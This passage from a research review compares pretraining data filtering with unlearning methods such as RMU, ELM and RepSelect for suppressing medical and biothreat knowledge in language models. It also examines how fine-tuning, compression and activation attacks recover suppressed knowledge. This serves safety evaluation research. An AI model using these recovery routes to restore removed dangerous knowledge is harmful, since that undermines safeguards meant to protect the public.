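The conversion starts with the unfiltered models. Each provides two numbers, the computation that went into training it and its loss on medical text. When both axes of a graph are logarithmic, these points lie close to a straight line, so loss falls roughly as a power of computation:

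L = a · C^(−α)

Here C is the computation, and a and α are constants that describe the line. Rathi and Radford took a filtered model trained with computation C_f and found the point on the line with the same medical loss. The computation at that point, C_b, is what an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. The slowdown is the ratio of the two, and for an exact power law it depends only on α and on two losses:

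slowdown = C_f / C_b = (L_f / L_u)^(1/α)

L_f is the filtered model's loss, and L_u is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same amount of compute. Shilov and colleagues had used a similar conversion to express the damage to benign knowledge. A developer wants the figure to be small for benign knowledge but large for harmful text.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with around 30 times for document filtering. This means an unfiltered model could match the token-removal model on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

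Researchers can also use the measure to compare versions of the same filter. For example, when Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of training, the slowdown was about a tenth as large as when they filtered from the start.

### How a modest perplexity can reflect a large gap

The next table is a hypothetical example in which α is 0.05 and the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.5 nats on medical text.

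| Slowdown | Loss of the filtered model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 2.50 | 12 |
| 30 | 2.96 | 19 |
| 7,000 | 3.89 | 49 |
| 1 million | 4.99 | 147 |

Loss falls so slowly with computation that an ordinary model needs thousands of times more training to lower its perplexity from 49 to 12. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore raises perplexity only from 12 to 49, which looks like very weak suppression next to the values that gradient ascent produces.

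The real losses seem to be of a similar size. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of harmful text. The RMU model started with a loss of 10.73, three times that of a token-removal model. The token-removal model's loss was therefore about 3.6, a perplexity of about 36. But a little fine-tuning on medical text quickly reversed most of the increase in loss that RMU had produced.

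### Limits of the conversion

The slowdown is very sensitive to α, the slope of the line. In the hypothetical example, a loss of 3.89 means a slowdown of 7,000 if α is 0.05, about 1,600 if it is 0.06, and about 64,000 if it is 0.04. The order of magnitude is therefore more reliable than the exact number, and the difference between 7,000 and 30 is large enough to remain clear despite this uncertainty.

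The figure of 7,000 probably also depends on extending the line beyond the data. Rathi and Radford say their models span two orders of magnitude in compute. If compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, and tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the largest model used about 890 times as much as the smallest. By either estimate, a model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they list. The figure of 30 is well within the range.

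Extending a straight line this way may exaggerate the slowdown. Some of the loss on any text cannot be trained away, so a more realistic curve adds a constant floor to the power law. On logarithmic axes, this curve gets steeper as compute decreases, so it reaches a given high loss at a larger C_b than the straight line does.

The conversion stops making sense at very high losses. Rathi and Radford's tokenizer has about 100,000 tokens, so an untrained model has a loss of about 11.5 nats. On the hypothetical curve, that loss corresponds to a slowdown of about 18 trillion times. Dividing the largest model's training compute by 18 trillion gives less compute than the smallest model needs to train on a single token.

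The problem is that a power law rises without limit as training shrinks to nothing, while the loss of a real untrained model is finite. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with the same problem in classifiers by adding a constant δ to the amount of data D:

L(D) = E + B / (D + δ)^β

E is the loss floor, and B and β describe how quickly the loss falls. With a suitable δ, the curve starts at the loss of an untrained classifier when D is zero. A loss above that starting value still has no compute equivalent, because no amount of ordinary training leads to it. Gradient ascent can easily push a model's loss that high. Such a result is best reported as "worse than untrained", since any slowdown computed from it would be meaningless.

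Even at moderate losses, the slowdown may understate how little medicine the filtered model knows. Suppose a large filtered model and a small unfiltered one have the same loss on medical text. The large model is better at English and at scientific writing in general, so it predicts the ordinary parts of the text better and must predict the medical parts worse for the losses to be equal. Removing unrelated tokens from the test articles reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because general language skill also helps in predicting technical terms.

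Roland and colleagues calculate a related measure, the compute ratio, from a single training run. They record an unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training, fit a curve, and find the step at which that model reached another model's final loss. The compute ratio is that step divided by the length of the whole run. With a set of children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.65 on those stories. That is a slowdown of only about 1.5 times, which is unsurprising because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps with another. The compute ratio compares a model with earlier stages of a model of the same size, whereas Rathi and Radford compare it with smaller models that had finished training, so the two kinds of figure shouldn't be mixed.

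### Why the slowdown grows with model size

Both kinds of filtering caused larger slowdowns in larger models because unfiltered models improve faster at medicine than filtered ones as they grow. If the filtered models' loss falls as C^(−γ), with γ smaller than the unfiltered models' exponent α, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − γ/α). For example, if γ is half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger.

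Roland and colleagues found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which they can pick up from benign text. Larger models have already learned most of these, so more of their improvement comes from facts about the subject itself, which a filtered model has no access to.

The trend also appears outside human language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on amino acid sequences, with and without viral proteins. Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, and the increase was greater in larger models.

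They also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using the rank correlation between each model's predictions and laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and only 0.071 for the filtered one. On other proteins, the increases were almost equal, at 0.232 for the unfiltered model and 0.231 for the filtered one.

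Loss was the more sensitive measure, showing an effect at every model size, whereas the effect on mutation scores was statistically significant only in the two largest models. However, among virus families with enough test sequences to measure, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss in the largest model, so the average is much less informative about the other viruses.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A growing slowdown therefore does not mean that larger filtered models know less. If a certain amount of knowledge is dangerous, a large enough filtered model might still reach it. Rathi and Radford also warn that the few examples that slip through the filter could make the slowdown shrink in much larger models.

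### Checking the loss against exams and written answers

Loss masking directly affects the loss that the test measures, which is why Rathi and Radford did not rely on loss alone. Training with masking does not teach the model to give a word like "catheter" a high probability in a medical sentence, so some of the rise in loss could come from unfamiliarity with the words themselves. Shilov and colleagues' bias correction would have reduced this part of the loss, but Rathi and Radford used the raw loss and checked it by testing the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical questions.

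The filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which follows the United States medical licensing exam. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on non-scientific subjects and on sciences other than biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores.

Document and token filtering both reduced scores on the two medical exams to near chance, although the slowdown was 30-fold for document filtering and 7,000-fold for token filtering. If computation grows with the square of model size, these slowdowns are roughly equivalent to shrinking an unfiltered model from 1.8 billion parameters to about 330 million and 22 million, respectively. The smaller unfiltered models were already too weak to give useful exam results. The exam results therefore support the claim that filtering works, but they can't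 confirm that one method is hundreds of times stronger than the other.

Written answers separate token filtering from document filtering better. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the main text, token filtering made the answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's. A figure caption gives factors of up to 20 for correctness and up to 3 for coherence and relevance. "Up to" might explain the difference in correctness, if one of the two token methods had a larger effect, but it doesn't explain the difference in coherence and relevance. In both versions, correctness suffered most and document filtering did less harm to the answers.

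The sample answers illustrate the ratings. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a bacterium. The model with document filtering also mentioned food poisoning but blamed the wrong germs, including *Salmonella*. The model with loss masking wrote fluently but attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model with token removal wrote about cells and then kept repeating the phrase "cell division".

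The third answer is what one would expect from a competent model that doesn't know the subject. The fourth looks more like a breakdown, but the breakdown seems limited to medical questions. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on everyday instructions. Any decline was very slight, and the test used a single random seed.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) independently repeats the medical setup with models of up to about a billion parameters. It mainly tests gradient ascent during pretraining, but includes both kinds of filtering for comparison. Because exam accuracy stays near chance in small models, *DETER* measures the loss on the text of each correct answer. The table shows how much filtering raised that loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

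| Parameters | Medicine, document filtering | Medicine, token removal | Biology, document filtering | Biology, token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token removal raised the loss on both medical and biology answers about twice as much as document filtering did. The medical result agrees with Rathi and Radford. For both methods, the loss rose roughly three to four times as much in medicine as in biology, so these results show stronger suppression with token removal but no clear gain in precision. They don't directly contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal medical loss. Glarou and Jaggi report these answer losses for only one setting of each filter at each model size. Their token filter also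 removed a larger share of tokens for the largest model, which may explain part of the jump to 3.04.

With document filtering, the rise in medical loss did not grow with model size. The slowdown could still have grown, because the same rise in loss corresponds to more compute when the starting loss is lower. In the earlier hypothetical example, a rise of 0.5 nats means a 22-fold slowdown from a starting loss of 3.0 and a 38-fold slowdown from 2.5.

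### Deep Ignorance: testing knowledge of biological threats

Medicine is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, which first appeared in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge closer to the dangerous kind. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on the biology questions from WMDP, which cover harmless knowledge related to biological threats. At this size, the unfiltered model answered about half of the questions correctly, far enough above chance to see an effect.

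The filters removed whole documents. A keyword search flagged every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from scientific texts on the subject. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

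O'Brien and colleagues asked the questions in two formats. In the usual format, the model is given all the options and picks one. In the cloze format, it is given only the question, and the option to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Filtering lowered cloze accuracy to about chance. It also lowered accuracy in the usual format, but less than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's activations when they relate to the harmful subject. Filtering did not appear to reduce general abilities.

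Part of the difference between formats may come from test-taking skill. When an attack on the model's activations raised scores in the usual format but not in the cloze format, O'Brien and colleagues suspected that the model had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Such tricks are less useful in the cloze format because the model never sees the options side by side.

The filtered model's chance score on the cloze test means that it usually doesn't give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Harmful perplexity can't show this by itself, since unfamiliar vocabulary could raise the model's loss on every answer while the correct one remained the most probable. In Rathi and Radford's own cloze tests, filtered models also scored around chance on medicine.

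Filtering real weapons-related text can have a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, apparently meaning that the models lost a third of their margin over random guessing. Without a loss or compute figure for the same models, we cannot tell whether this filter was weaker than the others or the test was less sensitive.

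O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models with the missing information in the prompt. They generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats and gave the models each question with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could use a passage they could not have written from memory. Loss on harmful text would not have revealed this ability. It measures what a model can predict from its weights and the preceding text, and a user with a search engine can supply much more information than that text contains.

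## RMU: high loss that fine-tuning quickly reverses

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) can raise a model's loss on harmful text much higher than data filtering does, but a little further training brings it back down. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with the WMDP questions, and many later studies use it as a baseline. Comparisons between RMU and filtered models give direct evidence that a model can have very high perplexity on harmful text while its weights still contain the knowledge.

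### How RMU scrambles harmful text

RMU fine-tunes a finished model. On harmful text, it pushes the activations of one layer towards a random vector. On benign text, it holds them where they were. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the training loss as

L = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here x_F is harmful text and x_R is benign text. The activation at the chosen layer is h in the model being trained and h₀ in a frozen copy of the original. The unit vector u has a random direction that stays fixed during training. The target's length is set by c, and the benign term's weight by α. For the chat model Zephyr-7B, Huu-Tien and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and changed only the weights of layers 5, 6 and 7.

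The first term reaches its minimum of zero when every harmful activation equals c·u, so RMU has a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. The objective doesn't include token probabilities, so a rise in perplexity on harmful text is a side effect of scrambling the activations.

With c at 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 but not in later layers, where activations were already longer than the target and training hardly changed their length. Huu-Tien and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the length of the original activations. A larger c further lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions but also did more damage to general knowledge.

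### Why the text becomes incoherent

Suppose the target vector is (3, 4, 1), and two words in a virology paper have the activations (0, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 0). Training moves both activations close to (3, 4, 1), so the later layers can barely distinguish the two words. The activations also lose most of the information they carried about the preceding words.

Huu-Tien and colleagues turn this into a formula by assuming that RMU has moved every harmful activation to c·u plus a small random error ε. If g stands for the later layers and W for the final matrix that produces the logits, then

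logits ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J describes how strongly the later layers respond to small changes in their input. The first part is the same at every position in every harmful text. The second is noise. The model's predictions therefore no longer depend on the content of the text in any useful way, and it writes wrong or meaningless answers.

The formula explains the incoherence better than it explains low confidence. How random the logits are depends on J, and Huu-Tien and colleagues say that the later layers are too non-linear for a complete analysis. They therefore tested confidence by having the models answer 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and recording the highest logit for each of the first 30 tokens. After RMU, these values were lower and less spread out than in the original model. This suggests that the model has become less certain but doesn't prove it, because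 adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The entropy of its predictions would be a more direct measure.

### A breakdown in one subject

RMU causes something like collapse, but mostly within the harmful subject, because the second term of its loss protects benign text. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the general exam benchmark MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. Yao and colleagues' method, which is based on gradient ascent, lowered biology accuracy by about 4 points and general accuracy by about 13, according to results listed by Huu-Tien and colleagues.

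Good general scores don't show whether the model still writes sensibly about the harmful subject. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, tested this when they compared RMU with their own method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). ELM trains a model to predict dangerous text as a novice would. To get the target probabilities, they ran the original model with two different introductions, one attributing the text to an expert and the other to a novice:

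p_target(x) ∝ p(x) · ( p(x | novice) / p(x | expert) )^η

ELM trains the model to assign lower probability to tokens that an expert is more likely to write than a novice, and η sets how much lower. Its target therefore resembles what a novice would write, whereas RMU's target is a random point in the model's activation space.

Gandikota and colleagues used each edited model to generate answers of up to 500 tokens to WMDP questions. They measured the perplexity of those answers under a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, and treated low perplexity as a sign of fluency.

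| Model | Version | Biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 71.2% | 62.1% | 9.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 49.4% | 40.1% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 33.3% | 57.2% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
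| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

The Zephyr results fit the theory. RMU and ELM suppressed biology knowledge about equally, but RMU's answers had more than twice the perplexity of ELM's. Both methods produced activations of abnormal size in the early layers, but the size returned to normal by the middle layers with ELM and stayed abnormal through the final layers with RMU. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this late disruption makes RMU's text less fluent.

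The Llama results fit less well. RMU's answers had lower perplexity than the original models' answers, even though RMU had cut the base model's general accuracy by 22 points. It had also suppressed much less biology. Repetition could explain the low values. One stripped-down version of ELM answered a question about viruses with "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor", yet its answers had an average perplexity of 9.54, lower than the 11.0 of the full method in the same comparison. The full method's sample answer used ordinary sentences, although they made little sense as a reply.

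### How quickly the loss returns

Several methods of detecting or eliciting hidden knowledge work poorly after RMU. Gandikota and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the activations of Zephyr-7B, and after RMU they did poorly at every layer. Huu-Tien and colleagues argue that RMU also blocks attacks that use gradients to search for a harmful prompt, because changes to the prompt hardly affect the scrambled activations.

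RMU does much worse on relearning tests, which measure how much further training on text from the suppressed subject it takes to return a model's loss to its original level. Rathi and Radford tested their filtered models and an unfiltered model that had undergone RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model started with the highest medical loss, 10.73, which was almost as high as an untrained network's. It still needed the least training to get back to the unfiltered model's loss. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, loss masking 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times as many.

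The RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually. This is probably because RMU moves all the harmful activations to roughly the same place, so a correction that moves them back improves predictions for thousands of medical words together. The later layers can then use what they learned in the original training. A filtered model has to learn the facts from the new text.

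RMU's disadvantage against document filtering was small, which is less surprising given that the document filter had missed a lot of medical text. The filtered model had therefore already learned some medicine and started much closer to the unfiltered model's loss. The RMU model started much further away but still reached that loss with less fine-tuning. Larger models of every kind needed less relearning relative to their original training, but the decline was steepest for RMU, so its disadvantage grew with model size.

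Shilov and colleagues found a larger gap on Wikipedia. They trained their models further until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the data. The last column compares the amount of biology text each model needed with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data.

| Model | Training steps | Biology tokens | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
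| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

SGTM started with a higher biology loss than the strict filter, but its loss stayed higher only for the first 150 steps, and both models finished together. The higher initial loss therefore did not make SGTM harder to restore overall.

Slow relearning can also result from general damage to the network, which might make it slow to learn any subject. SGTM had a higher loss on general articles than the filtered models did, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. In the later stages, SGTM's loss followed the same course as the weakly filtered model's. By this comparison, SGTM is about as hard to restore as the weakly filtered model.

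### Separating recovery from new learning

Critics can object that a relearning test partly measures new learning, since further training on biology also teaches the model biology. Given enough text, even a model that had never seen the subject would reach the original loss.

Fine-tuning a model that was never exposed to the material addresses this objection by showing how much text it takes to learn the material from scratch. If an unlearned model needs about as much text, the test gives no evidence that it kept the knowledge. If it needs far less, its weights must have contained something that made relearning easier.

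The filtered models serve as this comparison in the Wikipedia experiment. If the RMU model had been learning biology from nothing, it should have needed about as many tokens as they did, 85 to 92 million. It needed 13 million, so new learning can explain only a small part of its recovery.

The filtered models are imperfect controls because their training data still contained some biology in articles on other topics. A model with no exposure to biology would probably need more text to learn it, which would widen the gap. The strict filter also removed chemistry and medicine, and lacking that background might slow the learning of biology. However, the model trained with the weak filter, which kept both subjects, needed almost as many steps.

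### Matching the outputs of a never-exposed model

An RMU model's predictions on harmful text are abnormal, so its fast recovery doesn't show whether a model with more natural-looking predictions would also relearn quickly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested the extreme case, in which a model's outputs are almost identical to those of a model never trained on the material to be unlearned.

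Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. They gave a randomly initialised network the same training. In both cases, the divergence fell towards zero.

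The researchers then trained all three models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. This held for every training setting they tried. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

The newly initialised network makes the experiment convincing. It went through the same copying as the bilingual model and ended with the same outputs, so neither can explain the difference in speed. The remaining explanation is the bilingual model's earlier training on Korean, which must have left traces in its weights that its outputs no longer showed.

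Perplexity on Korean could therefore barely separate the model that had learned the language from the one that never had. Similarly, a model whose perplexity on harmful text matches that of a model never exposed to such text may still have knowledge that further training quickly restores. The models were very small, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, so the size of the effect may differ in large models for which harmful text is a smaller share of the training data.

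*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) distinguishes three depths of unlearning. A model may merely stop expressing the knowledge, its internal representation of the knowledge may weaken, or the model may become equivalent to one retrained without the harmful text. The paper concludes that none of the method families it reviewed achieves the third. The Korean experiment shows that equivalence has to cover more than outputs. It should at least include how the model responds to further training.

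### Copying the outputs into a new network

The newly initialised network relearned slowly, which suggested a way to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new network to copy the unlearned network's predictions, a process called distillation. The new network doesn't inherit the old one's weights, so it doesn't pick up most of the hidden knowledge.

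Models unlearned with RMU, MaxEnt and the gradient difference method all relearned much more slowly after distillation, in some cases almost as slowly as the never-exposed model. RMU did worst in arithmetic. Before distillation, the RMU model got 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. A new network can only copy the model it is trained to imitate, so a poor unlearning result carries over.

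Distilling into an entirely new network costs a lot of computation. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model only partly and then repaired it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α (unrelated to RMU's α) sets the amount of damage. With α at 0, the model is unchanged. With α and β both at 1, it is a new random network. At the strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one never exposed to the material, using 60–80% of the computation needed to train the never-exposed model.

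### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model before they release it, and compression alone can sometimes undo unlearning. Four-bit compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. If unlearning moved a weight by much less than the gap between two levels, the original and changed weights will usually round to the same level.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate this gap at 0.00084 for weights in Llama 3.1 8B. In the methods they tested, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller. Some traces of unlearning can still survive rounding, because a change of a hundredth of the gap pushes about one weight in a hundred across a boundary, and those weights then move by a whole level.

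The effect of compression differs greatly between methods. *MUSE*, a benchmark for forgetting books and news articles, measures how much of the text a model can still recall. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that compression raised one recall score from 6 to 39 for NPO with added protection for benign text. The compressed original model scored 46, and a compressed model retrained without the text scored 20. For RMU, the score fell from 27 to 22, so compression did not restore the forgotten text.

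Two other papers support this. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also found strong recovery with NPO. After compression, the NPO model scored 71 on word-for-word recall of books, compared with 85 for the original model. *KUDA* (2026), whose method changes internal representations as RMU does, reports no consistent recovery.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the problem as systematic, but their evidence is weaker than that claim, and they did not test RMU. After gradient ascent, compression raised one model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 31%, far below the original 76%. The model's general accuracy had already fallen from 60% to 24%. In the text, they report a recovery of 6 to 7 points for gradient-based methods, but their table shows 5 points for this case.

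Making fewer but larger changes to a model's weights helps unlearning persist after the weights are rounded. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) does this by freezing the original weights and concentrating the unlearning in a small set of added ones.

RMU resisted compression on *MUSE*, but fine-tuning quickly reversed its effects in the medical and biology experiments, so resistance to compression is not evidence that a method has removed knowledge. Perplexity on harmful text may also differ between the full-precision model and the compressed model that people use, so evaluators should score both.

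### More selective unlearning

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue that most unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the same parts of the network that relearning changes. They ran text on biological threats through Llama 3.1 8B and found the directions along which the model's activations varied most. These directions mainly represented common English words and broad terms such as "virus", and the top 50 also accounted for 36% of the variation on benign text.

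Within the directions they analysed, 34% of the weight change from relearning was along those 50. For four common unlearning methods, the share was between 33% and 41%. RepSelect dampens the most prominent directions before each update, which cuts the share to about 6% and leaves mostly directions specific to the harmful text. RMU changes too few layers to be included in the comparison, so this explanation remains untested for it.

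Sondej and colleagues compared methods at equal damage by stopping each one when the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a fixed small amount. They then measured the average probability per token that the model gave to correct answers to questions about biological threats. The relearning text did not include the test questions.

| Condition | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
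| Before any attempt at recovery | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After relearning | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After 4-bit compression | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

Relearning nearly doubled RepSelect's score but left it far below the original model's. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect retained a reduction 4 to 40 times larger after relearning than the best of five other methods, including RMU. Its initial suppression was modest when measured as perplexity. An average probability of 2% corresponds to a perplexity of very roughly 50, compared with about 46,000 for Rathi and Radford's RMU model on medical text.

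RMU did poorly here partly because of the strict limit on damage. Within that limit, it had barely lowered the probability of the correct answers even before relearning, so there was little suppression to reverse.

The original model's score rose only from 16.0% to 16.8%, which suggests that the relearning text taught little that helped with the test questions. The original model is a weaker control than a model never trained on the harmful text, because it may have less to gain from reading about a subject it already knows. No such version of Llama 3.1 was available, so the experiment can't show whether a score of 3.8% reflects some remaining knowledge or is what a model ignorant of the subject would get.

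## Perplexity on benign text as a test of what was kept

Suppressing harmful knowledge is only useful if the model keeps the rest of what it knows. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) gives the usual rule that, after successful unlearning, loss is higher on questions the model should forget and unchanged or lower on other questions. The second part of this rule is harder to apply than it looks, because perplexity on benign text can rise even though the model still gives the same answers, and it can stay flat while the model loses knowledge of subjects close to the harmful one.

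### How damage spreads from the unlearned text

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They grouped passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into ten subjects by similarity of meaning. They drew ten sets of 50 passages from each subject and trained the models to unlearn each set separately, using two chat models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and three methods (gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL). UNDIAL trains a model to copy a version of its own predictions in which the scores of the unwanted tokens have been lowered.

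For each unlearned model, they divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before it, using text at three levels of closeness to the unlearned material. Level 1 is the unlearned passages themselves, where unlearning is meant to raise perplexity. Levels 2 and 3 are benign text, with level 2 covering other passages on the same subject and level 3 covering passages on the other nine subjects.

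The average ratio fell with distance for every combination of model and method. Gradient ascent did the most damage. On Llama, it multiplied perplexity by 5.20 on the unlearned passages, 3.80 on the same subject and 2.42 on other subjects. These ratios correspond to loss increases of roughly 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88 nats, so loss rose more than half as much on other subjects as on the unlearned passages. (The conversion is approximate because a few badly damaged passages pull up an average of ratios.) NPO and UNDIAL did much less damage, raising perplexity on the unlearned passages by only 5% to 65%.

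Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. They trained simple statistical models to predict a collateral damage ratio:

ρ = log(benign perplexity after / before) / log(harmful perplexity after / before)

A value of 0 means that unlearning did not damage the model's performance on benign text, and 1 means that it did as much damage there as on the unlearned text. The best single predictor of this damage was the distance between the two sets of text in an embedding space, where passages with similar meanings are close together. The damage was greater when the benign text was closer to the unlearned text. It is unclear how accurate the predictions were, because for UNDIAL the paper gives a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 across the two models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another, apparently from the same test.

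### Checking the damage with questions

Higher perplexity does not establish that the model lost any facts, so Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages and had the models answer them without seeing the text. They did this only for Llama with gradient ascent.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
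| Unlearned | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell in the same order as perplexity rose, which supports using perplexity to detect damage, but perplexity is a poor guide to the size of the damage. The loss on same-subject passages rose about 78% as much as the loss on the unlearned passages, but accuracy fell only 39% as much. The gap between 3.6 and 2.9 points could also be chance unless the test was very large.

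Perplexity on the unlearned passages rose fivefold, yet the model still answered more than half the questions correctly. Perplexity on harmful text may therefore also be an unreliable measure of what a model still knows.

### Higher perplexity with the same answers

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found a much weaker link between benign perplexity and performance. They used gradient ascent to make GPT-Neo models forget memorized training passages, such as lists of email addresses. In the main experiment, each run covered 32 passages of 200 tokens and stopped when the model could reproduce them no better than text it had never seen.

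The researchers then measured perplexity on WikiText and on the Pile, GPT-Neo's training data. They also tested the models on nine benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. They scored the dialogue tasks by how many words a model's replies shared with the reference replies.

| Parameters | Pile perplexity | WikiText perplexity | Average benchmark accuracy | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.8 → 577.6 | 38.3 → 1,986 | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
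| 1.3 billion | 11.5 → 15.8 | 18.6 → 26.8 | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 → 17.9 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity on WikiText rose by 44% while average accuracy hardly changed. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent flattens the model's probabilities without affecting which token is most likely.

Suppose the next word in a benign sentence is "Paris". Before unlearning, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.20, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other words. After unlearning, "Paris" has 0.42, "Lyon" has 0.22 and the other words share 0.36. The loss on "Paris" rises from 0.51 to 0.87 nats and its perplexity from 1.67 to 2.38, an increase of 43%. But "Paris" is still the most likely word, so the model would still choose it on a test.

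Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their other results suggest that it is incomplete. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's dialogue score fell by about a quarter. If the most likely token had stayed the same everywhere, a model that always outputs that token would have given the same replies as before.

The steady benchmark average also includes gains and losses that cancelled out. Over the five runs with that model, accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, rose from 57.4% to an average of 62.1%, while accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56.6% to 53.7%.

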